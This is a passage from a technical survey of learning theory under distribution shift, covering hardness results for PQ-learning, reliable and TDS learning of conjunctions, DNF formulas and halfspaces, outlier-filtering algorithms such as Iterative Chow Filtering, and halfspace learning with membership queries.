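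A halfspace has margin γ on a set of inputs of length at most 1 if every input lies at least γ from the boundary. A margin usually makes learning easier. The perceptron, an algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, makes on the order of 1/γ² mistakes on noise-free data in any number of dimensions.

Conjunctions have a margin of at least 1/d when each bit is written as 1/√d or −1/√d, so that every input has length 1. The sum of k literals is k/√d if all of them are true and at most (k − 2)/√d if any is false. A boundary halfway between these values is at distance 1/√(kd) from the nearest possible inputs, which is at least 1/d because k ≤ d. A PQ-learner for halfspaces with running time polynomial in d and 1/γ would therefore PQ-learn conjunctions in polynomial time, and so PAC-learn DNF formulas. The argument does not apply to a margin that stays fixed as d grows.

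The consequences are stronger for halfspaces without a margin. An intersection of s halfspaces is 0 exactly where at least one of the s opposite halfspaces is 1, so swapping the labels turns it into an OR of halfspaces. The argument for DNF formulas works for ORs of functions from any class, so a reliable learner for halfspaces would PAC-learn intersections of s halfspaces. With balanced labels, the learner's output beats guessing if 2ε < 1/(2s), or s < 1/(4ε). For example, ε = 0.01 is enough for 24 halfspaces.

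An accuracy of 0.12 is enough for two halfspaces, and Klivans and colleagues note in 2026 that no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for this case. Even a very crude reliable learner for halfspaces would therefore solve an old open problem. For conjunctions, a fixed accuracy gives no such barrier, because it leads only to DNF formulas with a fixed number of terms s, which already have PAC learners with running time d^{O(s)}. The reduction does not rule out a reliable learner for conjunctions that takes time d^{O(1/ε)}, but such a learner would not be efficient under the definition, which requires time polynomial in 1/ε.

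Distribution-free TDS learning is as hard as PQ-learning, so these barriers, including the one for halfspaces with a margin, also apply to learners that may reject the whole test set.

### How hard DNF formulas appear to be

Servedio's survey lists 2^{Õ(d^{1/3}·log s)} as the best known running time for PAC learning DNF formulas with s terms. He and Klivans proved this bound in 2004 by showing that every such formula is the sign of a polynomial of degree O(d^{1/3}·log s), which linear programming can find. It improved on Bshouty's 1996 bound, whose exponent was about √d. The method cannot give a much better bound, because Minsky and Papert described a formula with d^{1/3} terms that needs a polynomial of degree of order d^{1/3}.

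The problem is unsolved even in the special case where the labels depend on only log₂ d of the d variables. Such a function is a DNF formula with at most d terms, one for each setting of the relevant variables that gives the label 1. For arbitrary distributions, nobody knows how to find these variables faster than by brute force. With d = 1,024, there are about 3·10²³ sets of ten variables to try.

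The lack of a known efficient algorithm is weak evidence of hardness by itself, but proving hardness without assumptions is far beyond current techniques. If P = NP, finding the best function in any reasonable class takes polynomial time, so Rejectron is an efficient PQ-learner. An unconditional proof that conjunctions have no efficient PQ-learner would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

Assuming P ≠ NP is not known to be enough to rule out an efficient learner either. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, attribute the difficulty to the learner's freedom to output functions outside the class. For example, finding a three-term DNF formula that fits a sample is NP-hard, because the three terms can encode a 3-colouring of a graph. Yet the class is easy to PAC-learn. By the distributive law, an OR of three conjunctions equals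 an AND of clauses, each of which takes one literal from each conjunction. There are at most (2d)³ such clauses, or eight million for d = 100, and elimination finds an AND of them that fits the sample. Hardness results for learners that may output any function therefore need assumptions about problems that are hard on average.

### Assumptions about random constraints

A k-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of k literals. If we draw far more random clauses than there are variables, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. A refutation algorithm must confirm this for most random formulas and must never label a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The task gets easier as the number of clauses grows, since the algorithm can ignore the extra ones. For N variables, the known efficient algorithms need about N^{k/2} clauses.

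Daniely and colleagues showed how to turn learners into refutation algorithms. Each constraint becomes a labelled example, and each assignment becomes a function in C. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, the corresponding function fits the whole sample, but random constraints produce random labels. The algorithm trains the learner on a small part of the sample and tests its output on the rest. Whatever form the output takes, it is mostly right if the constraints are satisfiable and no better than guessing if they are random. Because a learner may use any polynomial number of examples, the result depends on the assumption that refutation remains hard with N² constraints, N³ constraints and so on, if each constraint involves enough variables.

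In 2014 Daniely and colleagues made such an assumption for a broad range of constraint types, not just ORs. They concluded from it that no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas once the number of terms grows with d, however slowly, and that the same is true of intersections of halfspaces. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015) disproved the assumption in *How to refute a random CSP*, which gives an efficient refutation algorithm for the constraints used in these proofs.

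Their algorithm exploits a statistical weakness that many constraint types share. A type has this weakness for a given t if no probability distribution over its satisfying inputs makes every set of t bits look like independent fair coin flips. About N^{t/2} random constraints are then enough for refutation. For example, if the constraint is "exactly half of the bits are 1", each bit can look like a fair coin flip, but not every pair of bits can look independent, because a 1 in one place makes a 1 elsewhere less likely. So t = 2, and roughly N constraints are enough, however many variables each one involves. For the constraints behind the DNF result, t = 4, and about N² are enough.

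ORs do not have this weakness. Every string of k bits with an odd number of ones satisfies an OR, and if we choose uniformly among these strings, any k − 1 of the bits are independent fair coin flips. The algorithm therefore needs about N^{k/2} clauses. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz use only ORs in their later proof (2016). They assume that for every power N^c there is some k for which random k-SAT formulas with N^c clauses are hard to refute. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm PAC-learns DNF formulas whose number of terms grows faster than log d.

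Allen and colleagues called this weaker assumption plausible and suggested that k might not have to be much larger than 2c. They cited Schoenebeck's result on sum-of-squares proofs, a powerful general method that can carry out all of their own refutations. With at most N^{k/2−η} clauses, where η is a small positive constant, the method takes time 2^{N^{Ω(η)}}. This is strong evidence against an efficient algorithm of this kind, but it does not rule out other kinds.

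In 2021, Daniely and Vardi restored the stronger conclusions of 2014, for any growing number of terms or halfspaces, under a slightly different assumption. Durgin and Juba had linked one-sided learning of conjunctions to a family of constraint problems, not only k-SAT, in 2019. Servedio wrote in late 2025 that the assumptions now in use have survived considerable scrutiny. Still, the 2015 failure shows that whether such an assumption holds depends heavily on the exact type of constraint.

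### Assumptions from cryptography

Kearns and Valiant introduced a different kind of evidence, based on public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can produce as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If an efficient PAC learner existed for a class that contains this function, she could use it to read other people's messages.

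Klivans and Sherstov applied this idea in 2009 to two cryptosystems of Regev, whose security depends on how hard it is to find an unusually short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Decryption in these systems amounts to checking polynomially many quadratic inequalities. If we add the products of pairs of coordinates as new coordinates, each inequality becomes a halfspace. So if the lattice problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm PAC-learns intersections of d^c halfspaces, for any fixed c > 0. Klivans and colleagues cite this work and a 2024 paper by Tiegel for the claim that, under suitable assumptions, the running time must be sub-exponential, which is far above polynomial.

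In reliable learning, intersections of more halfspaces correspond to a smaller error ε. With d^c halfspaces, ε is about 1/(4d^c), so these proofs make a learner with running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε unlikely. They do not cover a fixed ε such as 0.12, where the only evidence is that nobody knows how to learn intersections of two halfspaces efficiently, and that the polynomial method fails on some of them. Sherstov proved that those intersections require polynomials of degree proportional to d.

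Cryptographic evidence also suggests that DNF formulas have no efficient learner. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed public-key systems in 2010 in which each decrypted bit depends on only O(log d) bits of the input. Such functions can be written as DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, so an efficient learner for DNF formulas, or an efficient PQ-learner for conjunctions, would break these systems. Their security depends on newer and less familiar assumptions about random combinatorial problems.

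### The order of difficulty

An efficient agnostic learner gives an efficient reliable learner, which in turn gives an efficient PAC learner. Reliable learning, PQ-learning and distribution-free TDS learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Under one assumption, agnostic learning is strictly harder than these three, and under another, these three are strictly harder than PAC learning.

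| Easier problem | Harder problem | Class that separates them | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | Reliable, PQ, TDS | Conjunctions | DNF formulas have no polynomial-time PAC learner |
| Reliable, PQ, TDS | Agnostic | Parities | Parities with noisy labels have no polynomial-time learner |

The two assumptions are not equally well supported. Many people have tried to learn parities with noise because cryptographic systems depend on the problem being hard. The evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn comes from four decades of failed attempts and the newer work on random constraints. In May 2026 Klivans and colleagues still described PAC learning of DNF formulas as an open problem for which researchers expect no polynomial-time algorithm.

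Even if someone found such an algorithm, PQ-learning could still be strictly harder than PAC learning. Conjunctions might be hard to PQ-learn for another reason, and halfspaces would still separate the two models if intersections of halfspaces remained hard to learn. The differences in difficulty between the models also don't hold for every class. Intervals are easy to learn in all of them, and parities are as easy to PQ-learn as to PAC-learn, up to polynomial factors.

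### Where the hard training distributions come from

Every hardness result here concerns learners that must succeed for all P. Real training data need not look like the data in the reduction from DNF formulas, where P consists of the inputs on which a hidden formula is 0 and boosting repeatedly reweights them.

Hardness depends heavily on the input distribution. If the inputs are uniformly distributed bit strings, an algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan PAC-learns DNF formulas in time d^{polylog(d)} for a fixed accuracy, far below 2^{d^{1/3}} for large d. This does not make PQ-learning easy for uniform P, since Q can still be anything. But the proof of hardness no longer applies, because the negative examples of a DNF formula are generally not uniform over all strings. Some learning problems remain hard for Gaussian inputs, but showing this requires separate proofs.

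## Learners for a known training distribution

The hardness results for conjunctions and halfspaces do not apply when the learner can assume a particular training distribution P, even if the test distribution Q is arbitrary. For example, P may be uniform over all d-bit strings or Gaussian with d independent standard normal coordinates.

A PQ-learner for a known P needs a method other than Slice-and-Dice, because half of the inputs that Slice-and-Dice gives its reliable learner come from Q. For example, if Q puts all its weight on a sphere of radius 100, a reliable learner whose guarantee holds only for Gaussian inputs may return anything. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) notes that every earlier PQ-learner for halfspaces with Gaussian P took time exponential in some power of d.

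### Halfspaces under a Gaussian

Suppose first that the boundary of f passes through the origin, so that f(x) = 1 where w\*·x > 0 for some unit vector w\*. Under a Gaussian, two such halfspaces with an angle θ between their normal vectors disagree with probability θ/π. A halfspace that fits enough training examples therefore has a normal vector ŵ close to w\*, say within distance r. This need not hold for an arbitrary P. For example, if all the training inputs lay on one line through the origin, halfspaces with very different normal vectors could fit them.

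The learner rejects every point x that two unit vectors within distance r of ŵ label differently, and it labels the rest with ŵ. Since w\* is one of these vectors, every label the learner gives is correct, whatever Q is. Moving ŵ by r changes ŵ·x by at most r‖x‖, so every rejected point lies in the thin wedge |ŵ·x| ≤ r‖x‖ along the boundary. For Gaussian x, ŵ·x is standard normal and ‖x‖ is about √d, so the wedge has probability at most about 0.8·r·√d. With d = 100 and r = 0.006, this is just under 0.05, and ŵ is within 0.006 of w\* once its error on P is below about 0.0019.

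The method takes time polynomial in d and 1/ε and needs no test data. Goel and colleagues trace it to Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, who used the same wedge in 2023 for TDS learning, where the learner may reject the whole test set. The method is a version of the rule that rejects every point whose label the training data do not determine. That rule rejects nearly everything for conjunctions under uniform P, but it rejects only a small fraction of P here because halfspaces close to w\* all disagree with w\* near the same boundary.

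For a general halfspace, f(x) = 1 where w\*·x > t, and the training data may contain almost no information about w\*. At t = 5, a Gaussian input has label 1 about three times in ten million, so a million training examples probably all have label 0. Always answering 0 is then nearly perfect on P. But Q may put all its weight where w\*·x > t, and the learner has no way of knowing the direction of w\*.

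Goel and colleagues treat moderate and large values of t separately. If t is moderate, the learner adds up the training inputs with label 1 and subtracts those with label 0. By symmetry, the result points along w\*, apart from sampling error. The learner then picks the threshold that fits best and rejects the points on which nearby halfspaces disagree. The number of examples it needs grows as e^{O(t²)}, because the rarer label has a probability of about e^{−t²/2}.

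If t is large, the learner answers 0 but first removes test points that lie too far out. It has to do this in every direction at once, since any direction might be w\*. Let s(x) be 1 if the learner keeps x and 0 if it rejects x. For a chosen degree k and a number ρ between 0 and 1, the removal procedure ensures that

E_Q[p(x)²·s(x)] ≤ (200/ρ)·E_P[p(x)²]

for every polynomial p of degree at most k, while rej_P ≤ ρ·TV(P, Q) + ε/2. The learner can meet this condition without knowing w\*, and the condition covers the polynomial (w\*·x)^k too. By Markov's inequality, the kept points beyond the boundary have probability at most

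(200/ρ)·E_P[(w\*·x)^{2k}]/t^{2k}

under Q. Take ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and k = 11. The 22nd moment of a standard normal variable is about 1.37·10¹⁰, so for t = 4.7 the bound is about 0.09, and for larger t it is smaller.

The degree k grows like log(1/ε), so the total running time is d^{O(log 1/ε)}. This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but the definition of PQ-learning requires a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Most of the results with a known P are therefore "efficient" only in a weaker sense. The exponent also matters in practice, since a polynomial of degree 11 in 100 variables has about 5·10¹⁴ coefficients.

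### How the learner removes outliers

The procedure considers only polynomials p of degree at most k with E_P[p²] ≤ 1, and it estimates E_P[p²] from training inputs. It first rejects every point where some such p² exceeds a very high limit. It then finds the p whose square has the largest average over the remaining test points. This is a quadratic optimization problem that can be solved in time polynomial in the number of coefficients. If the largest average is at most about 50/ρ, the procedure stops, and the condition on E_Q[p²·s] holds up to sampling error.

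Otherwise, it looks for a threshold τ such that p(x)² > τ at least 10/ρ times as often among the remaining test points as under P. It then rejects every x with p(x)² > τ and searches again.

A suitable τ always exists. The average of p² is the area under the curve that gives, for each τ, the probability that p² exceeds τ. If the curve for the test points were everywhere below 10/ρ times the curve for P, the average of p² over the test points would be less than 10/ρ, and the procedure would already have stopped. Each region's probability under P is at most ρ/10 times the share of test points it removes. These shares add up to at most 1, so the removed regions have total probability at most ρ/10 under P.

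Similar filters already existed for learning from corrupted data. A 2018 version by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart required a limit on the fraction of outliers, so it cannot be used when Q may consist entirely of outliers. Its bound on the polynomials' averages also grew with their degree. The bound of Goel and colleagues does not depend on the degree, so their filter can be used for many classes besides halfspaces.

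### Sandwiching with a small squared gap

Suppose that for every f in C there are polynomials p_low and p_up of degree at most k such that

p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x, and E_P[(p_up − p_low)²] is small.

Such a pair "sandwiches" f. For example, let P be uniform over bit strings and let f be a decision tree with 100 leaves, which reads one bit at a time until it reaches a labeled leaf. Suppose we cut the tree off after 14 bits. The indicator that an input follows a given path of at most 14 bits is a product of at most 14 factors, each x_i or 1 − x_i, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 14. Let p_low and p_up both equal f on inputs that reach a leaf within 14 bits, and let p_low be 0 and p_up be 1 on inputs that reach a cut. There are at most 100 cuts, and an input reaches each with probability 2^{−14}, so the gap p_up − p_low is 1 with probability at most 0.0062 and is otherwise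 0.

The PQ-learner needs no knowledge of these polynomials beyond a bound on their degree. It fits a polynomial p̂ of degree k to the training labels by least squares and defines h(x) = 1 where p̂(x) > ½. It then runs the outlier filter and outputs h(x) on the points that remain. Where h is wrong, p̂ differs from f by at least ½, and therefore

err_Q ≤ 4·E_Q[(f − p̂)²·s] ≤ 8·E_Q[(p_up − p_low)²·s] + 8·E_Q[(p_low − p̂)²·s].

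The last step replaces f with p_low, using that f − p_low is never larger than p_up − p_low. Both terms on the right are averages of squared polynomials, so the filter ensures that they are at most 200/ρ times as large under Q as under P. Both are small under P, the first by assumption and the second because p̂ fits f at least about as well as p_low does.

Sandwiching bounds the error at every x by a polynomial whose average under Q the learner can control. A polynomial that is only close to f on average under P would not be enough. For example, the constant 0 is very close under P to a halfspace with t = 5, but it is wrong at every point beyond the boundary, and all of Q's mass may lie there.

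For uniform P, this method learns decision trees with s leaves in time d^{O(log(s/ε))}. These trees include conjunctions, which are probably hard to PQ-learn for arbitrary P. The method learns intersections of ℓ halfspaces in time d^{Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴)} under Gaussian or uniform P. For DNF formulas of size s, though, the best known squared-gap bound has degree about √s, so the method takes time d^{Õ(√s)}.

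### Iterative Chow Filtering

For DNF formulas, the difficulty is bounding the average squared gap between p_up and p_low, which can be large even when the average gap is small. If the gap is 1,000 on one input in a million and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.001 but the average of its square is 1. In 2008, Braverman proved that constant-depth circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, have low-degree sandwiching polynomials with a small average gap. DNF formulas are the two-layer case, and for formulas with s gates the degree is a power of log s.

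Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues showed in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) that a small average gap is enough for PQ-learning. Their learner first finds the low-degree polynomial with the smallest average absolute distance to the training labels, then rounds its values to 0 or 1 to get a classifier c. Like Slice-and-Dice, it then compares P and Q separately where c = 1 and where c = 0, but it finds the differences with polynomials instead of a reliable learner.

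The name comes from Chow parameters, which are the averages of c(x) times a low-degree monomial (a product of coordinates) and are named after C. K. Chow's 1961 work. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and others showed in 2024 that, for TDS learning, it is enough to check that both these averages and the averages of the monomials themselves are nearly the same under P and Q.

A selective classifier cannot aim for equal averages under P and Q. Let P be uniform on [−1, 1], let Q be uniform on [0, 1], and let c(x) = 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of c under P is ½. A learner that rejects at most 5 per cent of P must keep at least 90 per cent of [0, 1], so the average of c under Q, with rejected points counted as 0, is at least 0.9. There is no reason to reject anything, because Q is P restricted to [0, 1].

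Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore ask only that no average be too many times larger under Q. For a factor R > 1 and every non-negative polynomial p of degree at most ℓ, the kept points should satisfy

E_Q[c·p·s] ≤ R·E_P[c·p] and E_Q[(1 − c)·p·s] ≤ R·E_P[(1 − c)·p],

up to a small additive error. In the example, E_Q[c·p] is exactly 2·E_P[c·p] and E_Q[(1 − c)·p] is 0, so both conditions hold for R = 2 without any rejections.

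These conditions carry the accuracy of c over from P to Q. Consider the kept points where c is 1 but f is 0. Because p_low ≤ f, the polynomial 1 − p_low is at least 1 − f, and it is never negative. If γ is the average gap between p_up and p_low under P, then

E_Q[c·(1 − f)·s] ≤ E_Q[c·(1 − p_low)·s] ≤ R·E_P[c·(1 − p_low)] ≤ R·(E_P[c·(1 − f)] + γ).

The same steps with p_up bound the points where c is 0 and f is 1. Together they give

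err_Q ≤ R·(err_P(c) + 2γ),

plus the small additive errors. No squares appear, because for a fixed c the error c·(1 − f) + (1 − c)·f is linear in f. The learner can therefore replace f directly by a polynomial above or below it.

### The filtering loop

Let g be either c or 1 − c. The filter uses polynomials p of degree at most ℓ for which the average of g·|p| over the training inputs is at most 2ε/(2R + ε). A limit on the average of p² also keeps the polynomials from growing too large. The filter first rejects every point where g·|p| exceeds a high bound B for some permitted p, then repeats three steps.

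1. Find the g and p for which g·p has the largest sum over the remaining test points, and divide this sum by the original number of test points.
2. If the result is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest τ for which the share of test points that remain and have g·|p| > τ is at least R times the share of training inputs with g·|p| > τ, plus a small constant Δ. Reject every point with g·|p| > τ and return to step 1.

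The constants ensure that step 3 always finds a τ. They set Δ·B = ε²/(2R + ε). If no τ between 0 and B worked, adding up over all τ would show that the result of step 1 was less than

R·2ε/(2R + ε) + ε²/(2R + ε) = ε,

and the loop would have stopped in step 2. Each round removes at least a share Δ of the original test points, so there are at most 1/Δ rounds. Every rejected region removes at least R times as large a share of the test points as of P, so the rejection rate on P is at most about 1/R.

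A rejection rate of 0.1 thus requires R = 10. The learner's error on Q can then be ten times the error of c on P, so the error of c on P must be about a tenth of the error allowed on Q. In the two-interval example, a filter with R = 10 stops in the first round because Q is at most twice as dense as P everywhere.

The full theorem gives error ε and rejection rate η in time polynomial in d^ℓ, where ℓ is a degree at which every f in C has sandwiching polynomials with an average gap of at most εη/8. It also requires that low-degree polynomials do not take rare but extremely large values under P. Gaussians, all log-concave distributions (whose densities have a concave logarithm) and independent bits meet this condition. The learner only needs samples from P, and what is known about P is used to choose ℓ.

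The table compares the running times that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list for a fixed error and rejection rate. A polynomial threshold function (PTF) is 1 where a given polynomial of the stated degree is positive.

| Class | P | Best earlier PQ-learner | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTFs of degree 2 | Uniform over bit strings | 2^{O(d)} | poly(d) |
| PTFs of constant degree | Gaussian | 2^{poly(d)} | poly(d) |
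| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave, with mean 0 and identity covariance | None | poly(d) |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform over bit strings | d^{Õ(√s)} | d^{O(log² s)} |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform over bit strings | d^{√s·(log s)^{O(t)}}, formulas only | d^{(log s)^{O(t)}} |

For DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, the new running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent of d is a power of log d. The running time of Linial, Mansour and Nisan's PAC learner is also quasipolynomial. For uniform P, protecting against an arbitrary Q therefore adds little to the running time in theory.

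The improvement is asymptotic. With hidden factors ignored and logarithms to base 2, log² s is smaller than √s only for s above 65,536. Some of the polynomials in the table also have very high degree. For PTFs of degree 2 over bit strings, the known degree ℓ is about 1/(εη)⁹, or 10¹⁸ when both rates are 0.1. At those rates, d^ℓ is smaller than 2^d only for d above 10¹⁹. For a single halfspace under a Gaussian, the general bound on ℓ is of order 1/(εη)², or 10,000 at the same rates, and the special method, which runs in time d^{O(log 1/ε)}, remains much faster.

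The older method's degree bounds are only the best known, so DNF formulas might still have low-degree sandwiching polynomials with a small squared gap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also leave open whether an efficient PQ-learner needs sandwiching polynomials.

### One-sided learning with Gaussian inputs

A separate literature covers reliable learning for a fixed distribution, with Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* studies positive reliable learning of halfspaces, in the same sense used so far, so the learner competes with the best halfspace that has no false positives.

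Spoiling the labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so an agnostic learner for Gaussian inputs also gives a reliable one. Until 2024 this was the only known method, and it took time d^{O(1/ε²)}. The new algorithm's time is polynomial in

d^{O(log min(1/α, 1/ε))}·min(2^{(log 1/ε)^{O(log 1/α)}}, 2^{poly(1/ε)}),

where α is the bias of the best halfspace, the smaller of the probabilities of its two sides. If α is a constant, this is polynomial in d and quasipolynomial in 1/ε. Agnostic learning appears to need d^{Ω(1/ε²)} even when the best halfspace passes through the origin, so that α = ½.

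Reliable learning is easier because the best halfspace has no false positives. Every example with label 0 therefore lies on its 0 side, while examples with label 1 may lie on either side. Some polynomial of degree O(log 1/α) detects the absence of label 0 examples from the 1 side. The algorithm uses averages of such polynomials to compute a low-dimensional subspace that contains a sizable component of the halfspace's unknown normal vector.

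The algorithm then moves its current guess in a random direction within this subspace. Each step improves the guess with constant probability, but the algorithm cannot easily check whether it did. It therefore repeats the whole walk enough times that, in at least one walk, every step is probably an improvement. These repetitions account for the large factor that depends only on ε and α.

The accompanying lower bound of d^{Ω(log 1/α)} for statistical query algorithms holds whenever ε < α/2. The proof uses labels on the 0 side of the halfspace chosen so that no polynomial of degree below about log(1/α) correlates with the labels. A statistical query algorithm, which sees only averages, then needs either extremely accurate averages or exponentially many of them. The bound relies on noisy labels, so it does not show that PQ-learning halfspaces, where f gives every label, takes as long.

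In April 2026, Huang and Juba proved a hardness result for a problem that they also call positive-reliable learning, but with a different goal. The learner must output a halfspace through the origin that contains as large a share of positives as possible. Let 1 − opt be the largest share that any such halfspace achieves. Their theorem says that for every constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a halfspace with a share of at least

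1 − opt − 1/(log d)^{1/2+c}.

The approximation factor on opt is 1, and the extra term is additive. The theorem assumes that learning with errors, the task of telling noisy linear equations modulo a number q from random ones, takes time close to exponential in d. Under the same assumption, the same additive bound holds for agnostically learning halfspaces through the origin, where the aim is to get within 1/(log d)^{1/2+c} of the smallest error.

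The best halfspace in this problem may contain negatives, and in the hard instances it does only somewhat better than random guessing. In reliable learning, an instance where no halfspace is free of negatives is trivial, because the learner may answer 0 everywhere. The result is therefore compatible with the faster algorithm of 2024. It also does not rule out any fixed accuracy, because 1/(log d)^{1/2+c} tends to 0 as d grows. Agnostic learning takes time d^{O(1/ε²)}, which is polynomial for each fixed ε. Huang and Juba's 2025 algorithm achieves a weaker goal in polynomial time, a share of negatives of about √opt. If the best halfspace contains 1 per cent negatives, the algorithm achieves about 10 per cent, up to logarithmic factors.

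### Whether the problems remain equivalent

The reductions from reliable to agnostic learning and from TDS learning to PQ-learning still work for a fixed input distribution. Slice-and-Dice, the converse reduction and TDSBOOST do not, because each runs its solver on a changed distribution.

Reliable learning does not imply PQ-learning for a fixed P if pseudorandom functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume. Such a function F_k is easy to compute with a secret key k, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its values from random strings. For a string of d bits with halves r and u, let f_k be 1 exactly when u = F_k(r), and let C consist of all these functions and the constants 0 and 1. If P is uniform, f_k is 1 with probability only 2^{−d/2}, so a reliable learner, or even an agnostic one, only has to choose between the two constants.

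Let f be f_k and let Q be uniform over the strings where f_k is 1. The training labels are almost certainly all 0, and an efficient PQ-learner cannot distinguish the test inputs from samples of P. If Q were P and f were the constant 0, the learner would have to predict 0 on most test points. So it also predicts 0 on most points of this Q, where the correct label is 1. A TDS learner fails in the same way, because it would have to accept if Q were P and so also accepts here.

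This example does not separate PQ-learning from TDS learning, since both are hard for C. In their equivalence paper of May 2026, Klivans and colleagues list the relation between the two for a fixed P as an open question. They write that constant-depth circuits under the uniform distribution have an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ-learner, and that nobody has proved a formal separation.

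Chandrasekaran and colleagues' filtering paper, which appeared in the same month as the equivalence paper and shares three of its authors, gives a PQ-learner for exactly this class and distribution, with running time d^{(log s)^{O(t)}}. This closes the gap described in the equivalence paper if "efficient" there means quasipolynomial time, as it almost certainly does, but not if it means polynomial time. A TDS learner must accept when P = Q, so it is also a PAC learner, and the classic PAC learner for these circuits takes quasipolynomial time. The general TDS result of 2024 uses the same sandwiching polynomials with a small average gap, and so leads to the same kind of running time.

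The filter also gives a tolerant TDS learner, which must accept whenever TV(P, Q) ≤ θ, not only when P = Q. Many earlier TDS learners compare averages of monomials and may reject the test set after a tiny shift. The tolerant learner accepts if the filter rejects few test points. When TV(P, Q) ≤ θ, the filter rejects at most about θ/(R − 1) of P and therefore at most about θ·R/(R − 1) of Q. With perfect labels, the error after acceptance is at most θ·R/(R − 1) + ε, or about 0.056 + ε for θ = 0.05 and R = 10.

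This class no longer distinguishes the two models, but the general question remains open. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that some TDS learners for special classes still have no PQ version, or even a tolerant one. Researchers have often found the missing PQ-learner by designing a filter for the class, but no known reduction turns a TDS learner for a fixed P into such a filter.

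## Learning halfspaces when the learner may ask for labels

Halfspaces probably have no polynomial-time PQ-learner that works for every P and Q. But in the paper that introduced TDSBOOST, Klivans and colleagues proved that one exists if the learner may make membership queries, that is, choose points and ask for their labels. This learner runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The learner must make all its queries before it sees any test data. Without this rule, it could ask for the labels of a random sample from Q and run an ordinary PAC learner on the mixture of P and Q. The rule suits cases like the messaging platform, whose staff can label public messages in advance.

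### Estimating the boundary

Suppose first that the boundary passes through the origin, so that f(x) = 1 where w·x > 0 for some unit vector w. Stretching or shrinking an input does not change its label, so we can assume that every input has length 1. The learner draws ℓ Gaussian points z₁, …, z_ℓ with variance π/2 in each coordinate, asks for their labels and computes

ŵ = (1/ℓ)·Σ (2f(z_i) − 1)·z_i.

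This adds the points with label 1 and subtracts those with label 0, as Goel and colleagues do with training data from a Gaussian P, so ŵ points along w apart from sampling error. The mean of |w·z_i| is 1 for this variance, so with enough queries ŵ is close to w in length as well as direction. The queries do not depend on P, so the estimate is equally good for every training distribution.

An input's margin is its distance |w·x| from the boundary. For a chosen γ, the learner makes enough queries that ‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ γ/3 with high probability. It then classifies x with ŵ if |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3 and rejects x otherwise.

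For x of length 1, the bound that gave the wedge for Gaussian P also shows that w·x is within γ/3 of ŵ·x. So if the learner classifies x, w·x and ŵ·x have the same sign and the label is correct. If x has margin at least γ, then |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3, so the learner classifies it.

For a boundary that misses the origin, where f(x) = 1 if w·x > t, the learner appends a 1 to every input. The halfspace in d + 1 dimensions with normal vector (w, −t) then has a boundary through the origin and gives the same labels. To label a point (x, c), the learner asks for the label of x/c and flips it if c is negative. The case c = 0 has probability zero.

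### Giving the data a margin

This method rejects everything if all the training points lie very close to the boundary. For example, with w = (0, 1), the points (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) have margins of about 0.001. If we multiply the second coordinate by 1,000 and rescale both points to length 1, they become (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), with margins of 0.707.

Such a change of coordinates, called a Forster transform, multiplies every point by a matrix A and rescales the result to length 1, so that the data spread evenly over all directions. The labels still come from a halfspace through the origin, but with a different normal vector. The learner can get the label of a point z in the new coordinates by asking for the label of A⁻¹z.

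"Evenly" has a precise meaning here. For points of length 1 in k dimensions, the averages of (u·x)² over k perpendicular unit vectors u always add up to 1. An exact transform makes the average equal to 1/k for every u, and the algorithm needs it to be at least 1/(2k). Let u be the normal vector of the halfspace in the new coordinates, and let s be the share of points with (u·x)² ≥ 1/(4k). Since (u·x)² is never above 1,

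1/(2k) ≤ s·1 + 1/(4k), and so s ≥ 1/(4k).

At least a share 1/(4k) of the points therefore has a margin of at least 1/(2√k).

The transform does not always exist. For example, if most of the data lie on a single line through the origin, no matrix can spread them out, because they stay on one line. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) proved in *Point Location and Active Learning* that an approximate transform exists exactly when no k-dimensional subspace contains more than a fraction k/d of the points. Otherwise, the learner looks for a subspace that exceeds this limit and works inside it, repeating the step if necessary. It ends with a k-dimensional subspace that contains at least a fraction k/d of the points and in which the transform works.

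Klivans and colleagues find either the matrix or the subspace using an algorithm from *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms* (Diakonikolas and Tzamos, 2022). Unlike in earlier methods, the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the coordinates have.

### How many rounds and queries the learner needs

In each round, the learner applies the transform to the training points that it cannot yet classify, estimates the new normal vector from fresh queries, and removes the points that it can now classify. The subspace holds at least a fraction k/d of the remaining points, and at least 1/(4k) of those have the required margin. The round therefore removes at least (k/d)·(1/(4k)) = 1/(4d) of what was left, whatever k is. After 4d·ln(2/ε) rounds, the share that remains is at most

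(1 − 1/(4d))^{4d·ln(2/ε)} ≤ ε/2.

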